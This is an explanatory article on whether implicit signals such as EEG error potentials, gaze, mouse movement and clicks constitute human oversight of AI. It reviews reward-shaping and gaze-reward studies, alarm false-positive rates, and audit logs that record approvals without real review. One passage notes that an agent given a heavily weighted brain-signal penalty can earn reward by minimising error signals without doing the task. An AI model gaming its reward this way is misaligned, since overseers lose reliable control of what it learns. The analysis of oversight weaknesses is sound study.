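# Can gaze, clicks and brain signals count as human oversight of AI?

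## What are implicit signals, and who calls them oversight?

Human oversight of AI is supervision by a person who can understand what an AI system is doing, judge it, and change or stop the result. Companies promise this oversight and laws require it, often under the name "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it as the mechanisms through which people "monitor, validate, intervene in, or override" what an automated system does, and people do all four on purpose.

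Researchers and companies also record implicit signals, which are reactions or traces that people give off without intending to evaluate the AI system. Someone watching a machine at work looks at some parts of the screen and skips others, hesitates, moves the mouse around and clicks to get to the next page. When they notice an error, their brain's electrical activity briefly changes. Software can use these signals to train a system or to steer it while it runs. A person who gives them off isn't necessarily overseeing the system, but the usual terms blur the distinction.

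In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system recommends an outcome for each claim, and a caseworker approves or changes the recommendation. Software logs where the caseworker looks, how long they pause and what they click. When the system recommends refusing one claim, the caseworker glances at the summary, pauses for four seconds and approves the recommendation without opening the attached payslips. The office can then send the log to the software's vendor as training data and also file it as proof that a human reviewed the decision. People already use logs in both ways.

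### From brain responses to clicks

Explicit feedback, the opposite of an implicit signal, is a rating, ranking, correction or comment that a person gives to evaluate the system's output. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) traces the distinction to research on search engines. People who give implicit feedback are pursuing their own task and may not know that the system treats their behaviour as an evaluation, while those who give explicit feedback know this and use an interface designed for it.

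Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the difference between explicit and implicit feedback mathematically. A system takes a measurement *m* from a person and has to translate it into a reward value. With explicit feedback the translation can be trivial, φ(*m*) = *m*, so that a rating of four on a five-point scale becomes a reward of four. Implicit feedback requires a statistical model, φ<sub>θ</sub>(*m*), whose parameters θ have to be fitted to data. For brain recordings that model is a decoder, a classifier that converts the raw signal into an estimate of a mental state or preference. A developer who uses implicit signals therefore learns from an estimate of what the person thought, which can be wrong even if the person's judgment was correct.

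Metz and colleagues separate intention from form of expression. They count a remark like "I was not satisfied" as implicit because software must interpret the words, even though the speaker plainly means to evaluate. The definitions above depend only on intention, so under them the remark is explicit feedback. Metz and colleagues classify facial expressions, gaze and error potentials in the brain as feedback given with no intention at all.

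Brain responses are the least intentional of these signals. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The error-related potential (ErrP) is an involuntary pattern in this activity that tends to appear when a person notices an error. A passive brain-computer interface reads brain activity, such as ErrPs, that the user is not deliberately producing as a command.

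People can direct their gaze deliberately, but mostly they just read. Pauses and mouse movements can also be deliberate but usually aren't, and they are harder to interpret. Metz and colleagues class thinking time as information about the person, such as how much they know, which makes it a poor guide to whether the output was good. The caseworker's four seconds might reflect confidence, boredom or a distraction such as a phone message.

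A caseworker who clicks "approve" does so deliberately, to close the case, and knows that this has consequences. The click is an implicit signal only in relation to the AI system, when a developer later interprets it as praise for the system's recommendation.

This ordering is less clear-cut in practice, because experimenters often tell people to pay attention and judge. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot with four participants, two of whom watched a cursor jump around a grid and were told to judge mentally whether each jump was acceptable. Their brain responses may have been involuntary, but the judging was an assigned task. A caseworker late on a Friday may not be judging at all, in which case the signal contains no judgment to decode.

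### Why developers want them

Researchers use implicit signals mainly for practical reasons. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) cite a figure of 1–3% for the share of users who give a chatbot's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and earlier evidence that asking more often can make users less satisfied. In robotics, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) object in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that button presses and preference labels interrupt the interaction and tire the user.

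Ratings matter this much because developers use them to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people typically see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then train the model towards outputs that people are recorded or predicted to prefer.

They cannot do this for every output, so developers use their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how a person would rate an output. The main model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

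Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring step. It trains the model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. It also limits how far the model can drift from its starting point.

Implicit signals can be used in either method. Chang and colleagues used them for DPO. They recorded the mouse movements and webcam-estimated gaze of 59 crowd workers reading chatbot answers, and trained a reward model on these traces. It correctly predicted which of two answers a worker preferred 64% of the time, against 55% for a reward model that used only the text. They then used its predictions to create the preference pairs for DPO. That accuracy is modest, since guessing gives about 50%, but a web page can log mouse movements from every user without asking them anything. Search engines have trained on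 clicks for decades for the same reason.

### Four roles, one phrase

A person whose signals a system collects can stand in any of four roles.

| Role | What the system gets from the person | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Source of training data | Reactions that later change the model | The vendor retrains the system on logged gaze, pauses and clicks |
| Monitored attendant | Signs of the person's own condition | The software detects fatigue and suggests a break |
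| Trigger for an alarm | A reaction that halts or slows the system | An unusually long pause freezes the case for a second look |
| Decision-maker | A choice that settles the outcome | The caseworker examines the claim and approves or changes the recommendation |

Only the decision-maker's role carries the power to override the AI system's output, which means to reject, change or reverse it. One person can hold several roles, and a single click can serve two of them. Mitchell and colleagues describe this with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks and stop to ask the user for permission. The user's approval authorises the action, and developers may later treat the same approval as evidence that the agent did well.

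The phrase "human in the loop" covers all four. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three lineages that have merged. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human's interactions help train the model. In the blog post *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, Saxton (2026), a writer with a background in defence technology, counts at least four arrangements under the phrase, from a person who approves each engagement of a weapon to a person who shaped the data before anyone switched the system on.

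Machine-learning researchers can use the term "human-in-the-loop" even when the human's signals don't affect the program. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025) describes its approach as "Implicit Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning". The researchers recruited 25 people and used infrared light to measure blood changes at the front of the brain. In the passive condition, participants watched a program play simple games or operate a simulated robot arm, and could not affect what they saw. The experimenters made the program's play deteriorate at random. Strictly speaking there was no loop, because the participants' signals did not change any program's behaviour, a step the researchers leave to future work.

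Kim and colleagues also place their method within "human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning", and they did train a simulated robot arm to move objects around obstacles. The brain signals came from an existing dataset of 12 people who had watched a real robot make mistakes. The researchers replayed these recordings during training, so none of the 12 was watching the arm that learned from their reactions. This is a sensible shortcut for testing a training method, but it shows that the phrase can be used even when the people who supply the signals never see the system being trained.

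Oklahoma State University's *OSU research uses brain signals to improve robot decision-making* (2026) has the clearest use of the phrase for the alarm role. Hemanth Manjunatha, who leads the work, says remote-controlled robots in places like nuclear sites still need a human "in the loop" for "high-level judgement and adaptability". When Manjunatha's system detects an ErrP, it can make the robot slow down, stop or hand control back to the operator.

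The attendant, a person who stands by in case something goes wrong, fits the phrase more loosely. The role comes from aviation, and sensors can check whether that person is still fit to perform it. *Neuroadaptive AI* (2025), from Zander Labs, a German company that makes passive brain-computer interfaces, gives the example of a cockpit system that detects operator fatigue "before it becomes critical".

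### Who claims what

Most of the research papers make a narrower claim than oversight. They offer "feedback" or "alignment", which means bringing a system's behaviour into line with human intentions and values. Kim and colleagues promise learning "without requiring explicit human intervention". Mihić Zidar and colleagues present passive interfaces as a potential source of feedback for language models, and report that their agreement decoder did not transfer cleanly to conversation. These claims can be true even if nobody is supervising the system, because they depend on whether training improves it.

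Some roboticists do speak of supervision, with fair reason. MIT News' *How to control robots with brainwaves and hand gestures* describes a 2018 system in which a "human supervisor" watched a robot move a power drill towards one of three targets on a mock aeroplane. An ErrP stopped the robot, and the person then chose the right target with a hand gesture, which forearm sensors detected. The robot's accuracy rose from 70% to more than 97%. The brain signal gave the person time to look at the problem and decide how to correct it.

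Zander Labs' *Passive BCIs for Reinforcement Learning*, an undated blog post from the GPT-4 period, goes further. It describes a drone searching for a missing person while a human operator who knows the terrain oversees it. When the operator senses that the drone is leaving the best route, their brain produces error signals. "Instead of manually steering with controls", the operator lets those signals guide the drone back.

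This is the MIT arrangement without its second half, and the operator never has to decide anything. If the decoder misclassifies surprise at a deer as disapproval of the route, the drone turns anyway, and the example does not cover how the operator would countermand it. The company counts it as an advantage that its approach could "eliminate the need for active human participation". That is an advantage for collecting ratings, but a drawback for oversight, which consists largely of active participation.

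Zander Labs' current product page, *SAMANAI*, is more restrained and offers decoded EEG as data for AI training, in the form of "reward signals and evaluation metrics". But according to Foresight Institute's *Thorsten Zander on How we could teach AI empathy using brain signals*, the company's co-founder believes passive interfaces may be the most concrete path to solving the alignment problem. The idea also has public funding. *Secure Society*, a programme page from Cyberagentur, the German agency for cybersecurity research, lists a 48-month project at Zander Labs with a budget of 29.85 million euros. The agency plans tests in safety-critical applications and hopes for autonomous systems that adapt to people's mental states "without active input".

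Few people seem to claim outright that brain signals can provide oversight. The most explicit example is a talk by Tom Burns, *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, which explores using the interfaces for "real-time human oversight" of advanced AI. It proposes a research roadmap and does not present a working system. Press coverage can be bolder. Gadget Review's *Robots Read Brain Signals and Stop Mistakes in Real Time* says of the Oklahoma work that "your subconscious becomes the ultimate safety supervisor", a much stronger claim than Manjunatha made.

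Software vendors also treat clicks as oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and vendors sell logs as evidence of it. WalkMe's *What Is an AI Compliance Audit Trail?* relays a checklist under which every AI-influenced decision generates an "oversight record", including whether the person accepted or overrode the output. Airia, another vendor, would also log the reasons for an override, and says a record needs such detail to satisfy Article 14. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a user's post on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, objects that an approval step does not by itself demonstrate effective oversight. This seems right, since the caseworker's log would meet the full WalkMe checklist even though the payslips were never opened.

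The closest real counterpart to the caseworker's desk is at the UK Home Office, where the IPIC tool recommends which immigration cases staff should act on next. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a freedom-of-information ruling by the UK's Information Commissioner, describes the process as the Home Office explained it. Staff accept or reject each recommendation, there are no targets for either, and "the final decision always rests with the caseworker". Accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, which staff must still enter in another system.

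The campaign group Privacy International, which obtained the training materials, gives a different account. *Automating the hostile environment* says that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, which the group submitted to the Information Commissioner in August 2025, argues that these "design nudges" encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The group also objects to the large-scale processing of migrants' personal data and to how little migrants are told about it. The Home Office says that IPIC "is not trained"; if so, the clicks do not feed a model. The dispute about oversight is whether an official who clicks "accept" has made a decision.

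## How are brain signals turned into a reward?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. A programmer usually writes the rule that sets the reward. A robot arm learning to move a drinks can might gain a point for delivering it and lose one for hitting the cereal box beside it. Researchers call this a sparse reward, because the arm makes hundreds of movements before it scores anything. A dense reward scores every movement, for example by how closely the arm follows an ideal path, but someone has to design it for each new task.

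Brain signals could provide a dense reward without anyone having to design it. A person watches the arm, and their brain's reaction to each movement serves as the score.

### From scalp to score

Most of this research uses the error-related potential (ErrP), a brief EEG wave that follows an error. The person watches the agent act while electrodes record their EEG, and software searches the recording for this wave. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) describes a negative peak about 80 milliseconds after an error in a choice task, followed by a larger positive wave between 200 and 500 milliseconds. When people learn of an error from feedback, a similar response appears 200 to 300 milliseconds after the feedback.

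The recording also contains a lot of unrelated activity, so the software cleans it first. Kim and colleagues, who trained the simulated robot arm, used data from 32 electrodes. They kept only frequencies between 1 and 20 cycles per second and cut the recording into two-second windows, each lined up with the moment the person saw what the robot had done.

The decoder, a small neural network, learns from recordings of participants watching a robot that makes mistakes. The experimenters label each window of the recording "error" or "no error", and the network learns to tell the two apart. It then outputs the probability that each new window contains an ErrP. The labels depend on what the robot did, so a window is labeled "error" even if the participant missed the mistake or didn't mind it.

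Finally, the training program subtracts that probability from the task reward, after multiplying it by a weight, λ:

reward = task reward − λ × P(ErrP)

Researchers call this kind of addition reward shaping. The agent then learns from the combined number as it would from any other reward.

### How much the brain signal counts

Suppose λ is 0.3 and the arm swings towards the cereal box. If the decoder puts the probability of an ErrP at 0.9, the arm's reward falls by 0.27 points, compared with only 0.03 points at a probability of 0.1. The arm can therefore learn from each movement, long before it delivers a can.

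If λ is zero, the brain signal has no effect. If λ is very large, the delivery points hardly matter, and the arm earns the most reward by making whichever movements produce the lowest ErrP scores, even if it never delivers the can. Some forms of reward shaping provably leave the best strategy unchanged, but a plain penalty for ErrPs has no such guarantee.

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) tested five weights for the brain signal on a simulated arm with seven joints. Without the brain signal, the arm succeeded in 22% of attempts. The success rate rose to 37% at a weight of 0.3, then fell to 14% at 0.5. The arm also had the fewest collisions at 0.5, which Kim and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. But the collision counts varied enormously (an average of 1.86 with a standard deviation of 15), so the difference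 may well be due to chance.

They added a slightly different term, λ × (0.5 − P(ErrP)), which is the formula above plus a constant at every step. The constant doesn't change which strategy is best if all runs last equally long. But if a run ends when the can arrives, the constant rewards the arm for taking longer.

The best weight also seems to depend on the setup. Kim and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 on their robot arm, and 0.7 worked best. They suggest starting low, so that the agent explores, and raising the weight later. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, instead lowered the weight as their agent learned a maze game. It started at 3 and fell to about 1.1 after 80 games and 0.15 after 240, which limited the damage from misread brain signals. In both cases the developer, not the person wearing the electrodes,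 decides how much that person's reactions count.

### Early experiments with robots and games

In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (2017), Kim, Kirchner and colleagues used no task reward. Their robot arm had to learn which of three hand gestures meant left, right and forward. A participant made a gesture, the arm moved, and the participant's brain response provided the only feedback on whether the movement was correct. The participants were present throughout, and their responses changed the robot's behaviour during the interaction.

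In tests with seven people using a simulated arm, the decoder caught 95% of wrong actions (its sensitivity) and left 86% of correct actions alone (its specificity). The average of the two, known as balanced accuracy, was 91%. With a real arm and seven participants, balanced accuracy was 90%, and the arm made about five wrong moves in 60.

Results varied between participants. For two of the seven people using the real arm, the decoder caught only 50% and 57% of the errors. The team also started the learning algorithm with three correctly scored examples of each gesture, although learning was still stable for the one participant they tested without them.

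This task suited ErrPs because the participants knew what each gesture meant and could see immediately whether the arm had responded correctly. A caseworker looking at a recommendation to refuse a benefit claim cannot tell so quickly whether it is right, and may need to read the payslips before having a reaction that would be useful to decode.

Xu and colleagues used three simple games played on a grid. Five people watched an agent make a move every 1.5 seconds. The researchers measured their decoder by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen wrong move as more error-like than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. The decoder reached 0.89 on a maze, 0.83 on a game of catching eggs and 0.77 on a game of moving a cursor to a target. The agent learned the maze 2.25 times faster with the brain signals.

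In Xu and colleagues' simplest method, the agent needs a human reaction to every move it makes while learning, or about 2,070 reactions per person. They therefore recorded people's reactions to sample games before training began, and used them to fit a model of which moves the person seemed to endorse. The model then supplied the extra reward during training. This took about 506 reactions. At one move every 1.5 seconds, that is roughly 13 minutes of watching instead of 52. Nobody was watching by the time the agent started to learn.

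They also showed that a decoder can transfer between games. After training on the egg game, it reached an AUC of 0.81 on the maze. Whoever labels mistakes in a game must already know how to play it, so a decoder that needed labels from the same game would be of little use. Transfer was weaker for some other pairs, such as from the maze to the cursor game, where the AUC was 0.68.

The best argument for brain signals in this work is a comparison with button presses. Xu and colleagues asked online workers to label the maze agent's moves by pressing one key for correct moves and another for wrong ones. When the agent moved every 1.5 seconds, the workers identified 74% of the correct moves and 53% of the wrong ones. When it moved every half second, they identified only 22% of the wrong ones. These figures already exclude workers who skipped more than half the moves.

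The EEG decoder did better on the maze, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the EEG participants were in a laboratory rather than online and never faced the half-second pace. Still, nobody can give a considered rating every half second, while an ErrP appears within about that time.

The decoder performed worse in a further analysis of 12 people on the maze, correctly classifying 73% of responses to wrong moves and 70% of responses to right ones. It did better when the agent moved to a wrong square (77%) than when the agent wrongly stayed where it was (72%), so failures to act may be a little harder to detect this way.

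### Recordings in place of people

Much of the recent work uses no live participants. Kim and colleagues compared three rewards for their simulated arm. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 54% of attempts with a hand-designed dense reward, 39% with a sparse reward plus decoded ErrPs, and none with the sparse reward alone. They call the 54% and 39% results comparable. That overstates the similarity, although success rates varied widely between runs. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis, reports the same experiment, so the two documents count as one piece of evidence.

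Responses recorded with a different robot can guide the simulated arm only if they are matched to that arm's movements. Kim, Shin and Jang used the same recordings for their own arm. They describe streaming the stored windows through the decoder in sequence but give no rule for matching them to what the arm did.

If the simulator replayed an error response whenever the arm made a mistake, it had already identified the mistake, and the brain recording only added realistic noise to that label. If it didn't, the brain-based reward had nothing to do with the arm's behaviour. At best, these experiments show how well an algorithm can learn from scores as noisy as decoded ErrPs, which is useful to know, but they don't show whether a person's reactions can teach an arm.

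Researchers at Tufts University use functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which tracks blood oxygen instead of electrical activity. It tolerates the wearer's movement better than EEG does, but the response arrives 5 to 7 seconds after the event, so it is better suited to detecting a stretch of poor performance than a single bad movement.

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), Santaniello, Russell and colleagues tested decoders on the 25-person dataset described earlier. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of bad performance that a decoder finds with the share of its detections that are right. The average score was 67% for telling good performance from bad (chance is 50%) and 46% for telling apart three levels of performance (chance is 33%).

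These fNIRS decoders largely failed on people they hadn't been trained on, with two-way scores falling to between 44% and 54%, around chance. After further training on a fifth of the new person's data, the scores rose to between 52% and 57%. EEG decoders seem to transfer better. When Kim and colleagues tested each participant with a decoder trained on the other eleven, accuracy was between 70% and 90% for most participants. The fNIRS participants also described watching the games as "boring", which may have weakened their responses.

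In a follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) went on to train an agent using recordings from 21 people who had watched or controlled a simulated robot picking up a cube. Each recording was paired with the robot movement that the person had seen or made, which avoids the matching problem.

Adding the decoded signal to the reward, as in the formula above, made little or no difference. The signal did help when the researchers added it to the agent's Q-values, its running estimates of the total reward each action will eventually bring. When they deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, the gain shrank as the errors increased, which is good evidence that the signal itself was responsible. However, the signal helped only early in training, and made no difference if introduced after the robot's success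 rate had passed about 20%.

The labels are the main weakness. The researchers labelled each movement by comparing it with a near-optimal program's choice, and they acknowledge that the labels are "not guaranteed to reflect the participant's true judgment". A participant who disliked an efficient but alarming movement would count as approving of it.

A driving study by Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, replaced even the recordings. The researchers recruited 32 people to drive in a virtual-reality simulator and analysed data from 20, excluding the rest for motion sickness or insufficient engagement. The car in front braked without warning every few seconds. The researchers looked for a surprise response in the EEG, a positive peak 300 to 500 milliseconds after an unexpected event, and discarded trials in which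 eye tracking showed that the driver wasn't looking at the car ahead.

They then trained a network to predict, from images of the road alone, whether the scene would produce a strong response. According to the paper's supplementary material, the network was right 82% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. During training, a self-driving agent lost points whenever the network predicted a strong response, which made the agent better at avoiding collisions.

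The method is easy to scale because it needs no EEG once the network is trained. The participants' surprise is also a useful sign of danger, but they were reacting to traffic during their own driving and never saw the agent drive, so it can't be read as a judgment of the agent.

### From robots to language models

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, applied the idea to text. They took stored EEG from 12 people who had read about 400 sentences from film reviews, and paired each positive sentence with neutral or negative ones. A decoder then had to pick the positive sentence from each pair. It was right 79.3% of the time with the text alone and 82.9% with both text and EEG. Replacing the EEG with random noise lowered accuracy to 75.4%. The EEG therefore carried some information, but most of the decoder's accuracy came from the text.

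Harada and Oseki used the decoder's choices as preference pairs for DPO, the training method described earlier, to teach a small language model to write positive film reviews. They report that it did about as well as a model trained on explicit human ratings. However, their "preferences" are sentiment labels. The readers never compared two sentences, and the decoder learned to identify the more positive one, so a reader who liked a harsh review better would still be recorded as preferring the positive one.

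*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* comes closer to real preferences. Electrodes recorded the brain activity of 21 participants as they judged pairs of answers from models that handle both images and text. The recordings contained some information about which answer people preferred. But adding them to existing reward models did not improve on the reward models alone, and the participants were already giving explicit judgments.

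Conversation adds another difficulty because nothing marks exactly when a listener should react. The agreement decoder from Mihić Zidar and colleagues did not transfer cleanly to conversation.

Among the experiments here that trained a system, the 2017 robot experiment is the only clear case of an agent learning from people as they reacted to it.

| Study | People | What the system learned | What supplied the reactions during training |
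|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Kirchner and colleagues | 7 with a simulated arm, 7 with a real one | The meaning of gestures | The participants, live |
| Xu and colleagues | 5 | A maze game | A model fitted to earlier reactions (main method) |
| Kim and colleagues; Kim, Shin and Jang | 12, the same recordings | Moving objects past obstacles | Replayed EEG from people watching another robot |
| Santaniello, Brower and colleagues | 21 | Picking up and placing a cube | Stored fNIRS, with the movements people saw or made |
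| Zhuang and colleagues | 20 | Driving without collisions | A network that predicts EEG responses from images |
| Harada and Oseki | 12 | Writing positive film reviews | A decoder applied to stored EEG and text |

Other systems have decoded ErrPs in real time, including several in the 13 articles on human-robot collaboration that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed. All of the reviewed work took place in laboratories, and average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%. The lowest figure is for the MIT drilling robot described earlier and comes from only two participants. With a decoder that weak, the supervisor presumably did much of the correcting through hand gestures.

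### When errors are rare

An ErrP can also trigger an alarm, but a decoder's accuracy can be misleading when it is used this way. Suppose the caseworker from the benefits office wears an EEG headset, and the software freezes a case whenever the decoder reports an ErrP. Suppose also that 20 of 1,000 recommendations are bad, and that the decoder has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Agarwal, Xu and colleagues report a sensitivity of just over 80% in *Playing Games with Implicit Human Feedback*, a poster on the maze work.

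If the caseworker notices every bad recommendation, the decoder catches 16 of the 20. It also raises false alarms on 196 of the 980 good recommendations (20%). The software therefore freezes 212 cases, of which only 16 (7.5%) involve a bad recommendation.

The experiments avoid this problem because their robots make many mistakes. Achanccaray and colleagues found that researchers mostly programmed errors into 20% to 35% of trials. If 300 of 1,000 recommendations were bad, 240 of the same decoder's 380 alarms (63%) would be correct.

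A better decoder can still raise mostly false alarms when bad recommendations are rare. If 20 in 1,000 recommendations were bad, a decoder with the 95% sensitivity and 86% specificity of the 2017 simulated robot study would be right in about 12% of its alarms. At that error rate, even a decoder that caught every error would need a specificity of about 98% for half its alarms to be right.

This assumes that the caseworker notices every bad recommendation. If they notice only half, the decoder catches eight of the ten they notice. The other ten produce the same brain activity as good recommendations, so the decoder flags two of them by accident. The software now raises 206 alarms, of which 10 (4.9%) are correct, and half the bad recommendations pass unflagged.

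Missed errors are likely in practice. In one of the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, participants did mental arithmetic while controlling a robot arm, and a high workload weakened their ErrPs. In another, ErrPs weakened in the second half of the task as some participants got bored. The signal is weakest when caseworkers are overloaded or bored, which is when an office might most want an alarm.

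Training tolerates decoder errors better than an alarm does, because it averages over many reactions. Suppose the decoder outputs 1 for an ErrP and 0 for none. With 80% sensitivity and specificity, the average penalty is 0.2λ for a good action and 0.8λ for a bad one. If people notice only half the bad actions of a certain kind, the average penalty for those actions is 0.5λ, so the agent still learns to avoid them, but more slowly. This helps explain how a mediocre decoder can speed up learning and still make a poor alarm. But if people never notice a certain kind of bad action, its average penalty is 0.2λ, the same as for a good action, and the brain signal doesn't teach the agent to avoid it.

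## How are gaze, mouse movement, hesitation and clicks turned into preferences?

Few people will wear electrodes to use a chatbot, but nearly all chatbot users have a mouse or touchscreen, and many have a webcam. Recording behavior with these devices costs far less than recording EEG, but the behavior is harder to interpret. An error-related potential (ErrP) tends to follow an error, whereas someone may look at a sentence for a long time because it is good or because it makes no sense.

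### Adding gaze to a reward model

Readers' eyes pause on a word, usually for a fraction of a second, and then jump to another. Researchers call each pause a fixation. An eye tracker records the fixations, and software converts them into measures for each word, such as the number of fixations, the length of the first one, and their combined length, called total reading time.

A standard reward model scores answers from the text alone. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person picks the first is modeled as 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), which is called the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

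*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) added gaze to this arrangement in a method called GazeReward. A language model represents each token (a word or part of one) as a long list of numbers. GazeReward uses a small neural network to convert each token's gaze measures into a list of the same length. It then either adds this list to the token's own list or places all the gaze lists in front of the text as a separate block. The pairs of answers and the training objective stay the same.

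On OASST1, a collection of chatbot conversations that volunteers wrote and rated, the best version raised the accuracy of one reward model from 65.5% to 71.5%. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 62.4%. The gains were larger on a separate benchmark, from 41% to 60.5% in one case, but the models without gaze did about as well as guessing or worse there, so they were easy to improve on.

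GazeReward uses two existing programs, rather than an eye tracker, to predict how long a typical reader would look at each word of an answer. The predictions depend only on the text, so they contain no information about the person who rated it. That person's explicit choice is still the only human reaction to the answer in the data. The gain could still be real, because the programs learned from recordings of people reading other texts and may have helped the reward model give more weight to the words that matter to readers.

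Most later work has also used synthetic gaze. *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling* (Galliamov, Titov and Pershin, 2025) found that predicted gaze made training converge faster, with equal or slightly better performance. One of its methods creates a dense reward by using predicted gaze to divide the single reward for a whole answer among the answer's tokens.

Readers take in more than the word they are looking at. In English, they pick up about 3–4 letters to the left of where they are looking and 14–15 to the right. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, therefore spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours, with the extent of the spread on each side learned during training. Accuracy on OASST1 was 74.8%, compared with 69.2% for a GazeReward-style model.

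The method's resemblance to human eyesight probably doesn't explain the gains. An equal spread on both sides reached 74.2%, and on HelpSteer2 training settled on a wider spread to the left, the reverse of how people read English. The largest gain, from 65.7% to 74.2%, came on UltraFeedback, where an AI model supplied the preference ratings and the gaze was also synthetic. These gains are evidence about how to process text, but not that anyone's eyes revealed a preference.

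### Recording people as they choose

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the gaze of 24 people as they read and rated chatbot answers in a laboratory, and found that participants read the answers they preferred differently from those they rejected. Where several people read the same answer, the researchers averaged their reading measures. This reduces noise, but it also hides what any one person thought.

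*Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of whether gaze predicts an individual's choice. In it, 30 people saw a text prompt with two AI-generated images and picked one, making 1,800 choices in all. They looked about equally at both images until the last second or so before choosing, then shifted their gaze towards the one they were about to pick. When they pressed the key, they were looking at the chosen image about 80% of the time.

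The location of the last fixation alone predicted the choice with 76% accuracy. Without the last fixation, predictions from measures such as viewing time and the number of return visits were 68% accurate. People looked at the chosen image only slightly longer than the other, for an average of 2.30 seconds compared with 2.13.

A developer who replaced the key press with the last fixation would therefore get about a quarter of the labels wrong. They would also need another way to tell when the person had decided, which the key press showed in this experiment. Gaze looks more useful as a supplement to the key press. People who switched between the images more often tended to be less confident. The number of switches separated high-confidence choices from the rest with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common category. A developer could use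 the number of switches to give less weight to choices that people weren't sure about.

### Mouse paths and webcams

Chang and colleagues did this work outside the laboratory, with the 59 crowd workers mentioned earlier using their own computers. Their dataset, IFLLM, covers 1,336 tasks. In each, a worker picked a topic, asked a chatbot at least three questions and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation. In 695 of the tasks, the website showed two answers side by side, and the worker had to mark the better one before asking anything else. The website logged mouse and gaze positions about ten times a second.

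Software condensed each log into features such as how far the worker got into an answer, what share of the answer that was, and how long they spent on it. A random forest, which combines the results of many small decision trees, then learned to predict the worker's stated preference from these features.

The workers' explicit labels are therefore still needed to tell from the logs whether a long look meant approval. The labels suggested that it usually did, since workers tended to prefer the answer they had read further into. Once trained, the reward model can estimate the preferences of people who never rate anything, assuming their behaviour means what it meant for these workers.

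That is a big assumption, because the workers read so differently. Some read steadily to the end, some kept going back, and some barely read the answer. They varied this much even after the researchers had removed 24 of the original 83 workers, partly for writing weak summaries of their conversations. A chatbot company that logs mouse movements from the public has no summaries to check. The workers also read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one, so the time someone spends on an answer depends partly on which side it is on.

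The reward model's accuracy of 64% is probably slightly too high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful features using the whole dataset, including the examples they later tested on. With all the features, accuracy was 61%. That is still better than the text-only models and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged the answers with no training on the task and scored 53%. The text may have helped little because the workers chose topics they didn't know well and capable models had written both answers. For the same reasons, the workers' preferences are weak evidence of which answer was correct.

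Removing the mouse data lowered accuracy to 61%, while removing the gaze data lowered it to 63%. The difference is about 12 of the 695 comparisons, which is weak evidence that the mouse data mattered more. Scrolling could plausibly explain the difference. Long answers didn't fit in the text box, so workers had to scroll, and the mouse then followed their reading closely. For short answers, mouse and gaze were only weakly related, and the reward model relied more on gaze.

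The mouse data mattered more in the next step. Chang and colleagues used each reward model's predictions to train eight small language models with DPO. GPT-4.1 mini scored the answers these language models gave before and after DPO on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy in predicting workers' choices | Average gain in score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own labels | Not applicable | 0.11 |
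| Text-only reward model | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Mouse without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |

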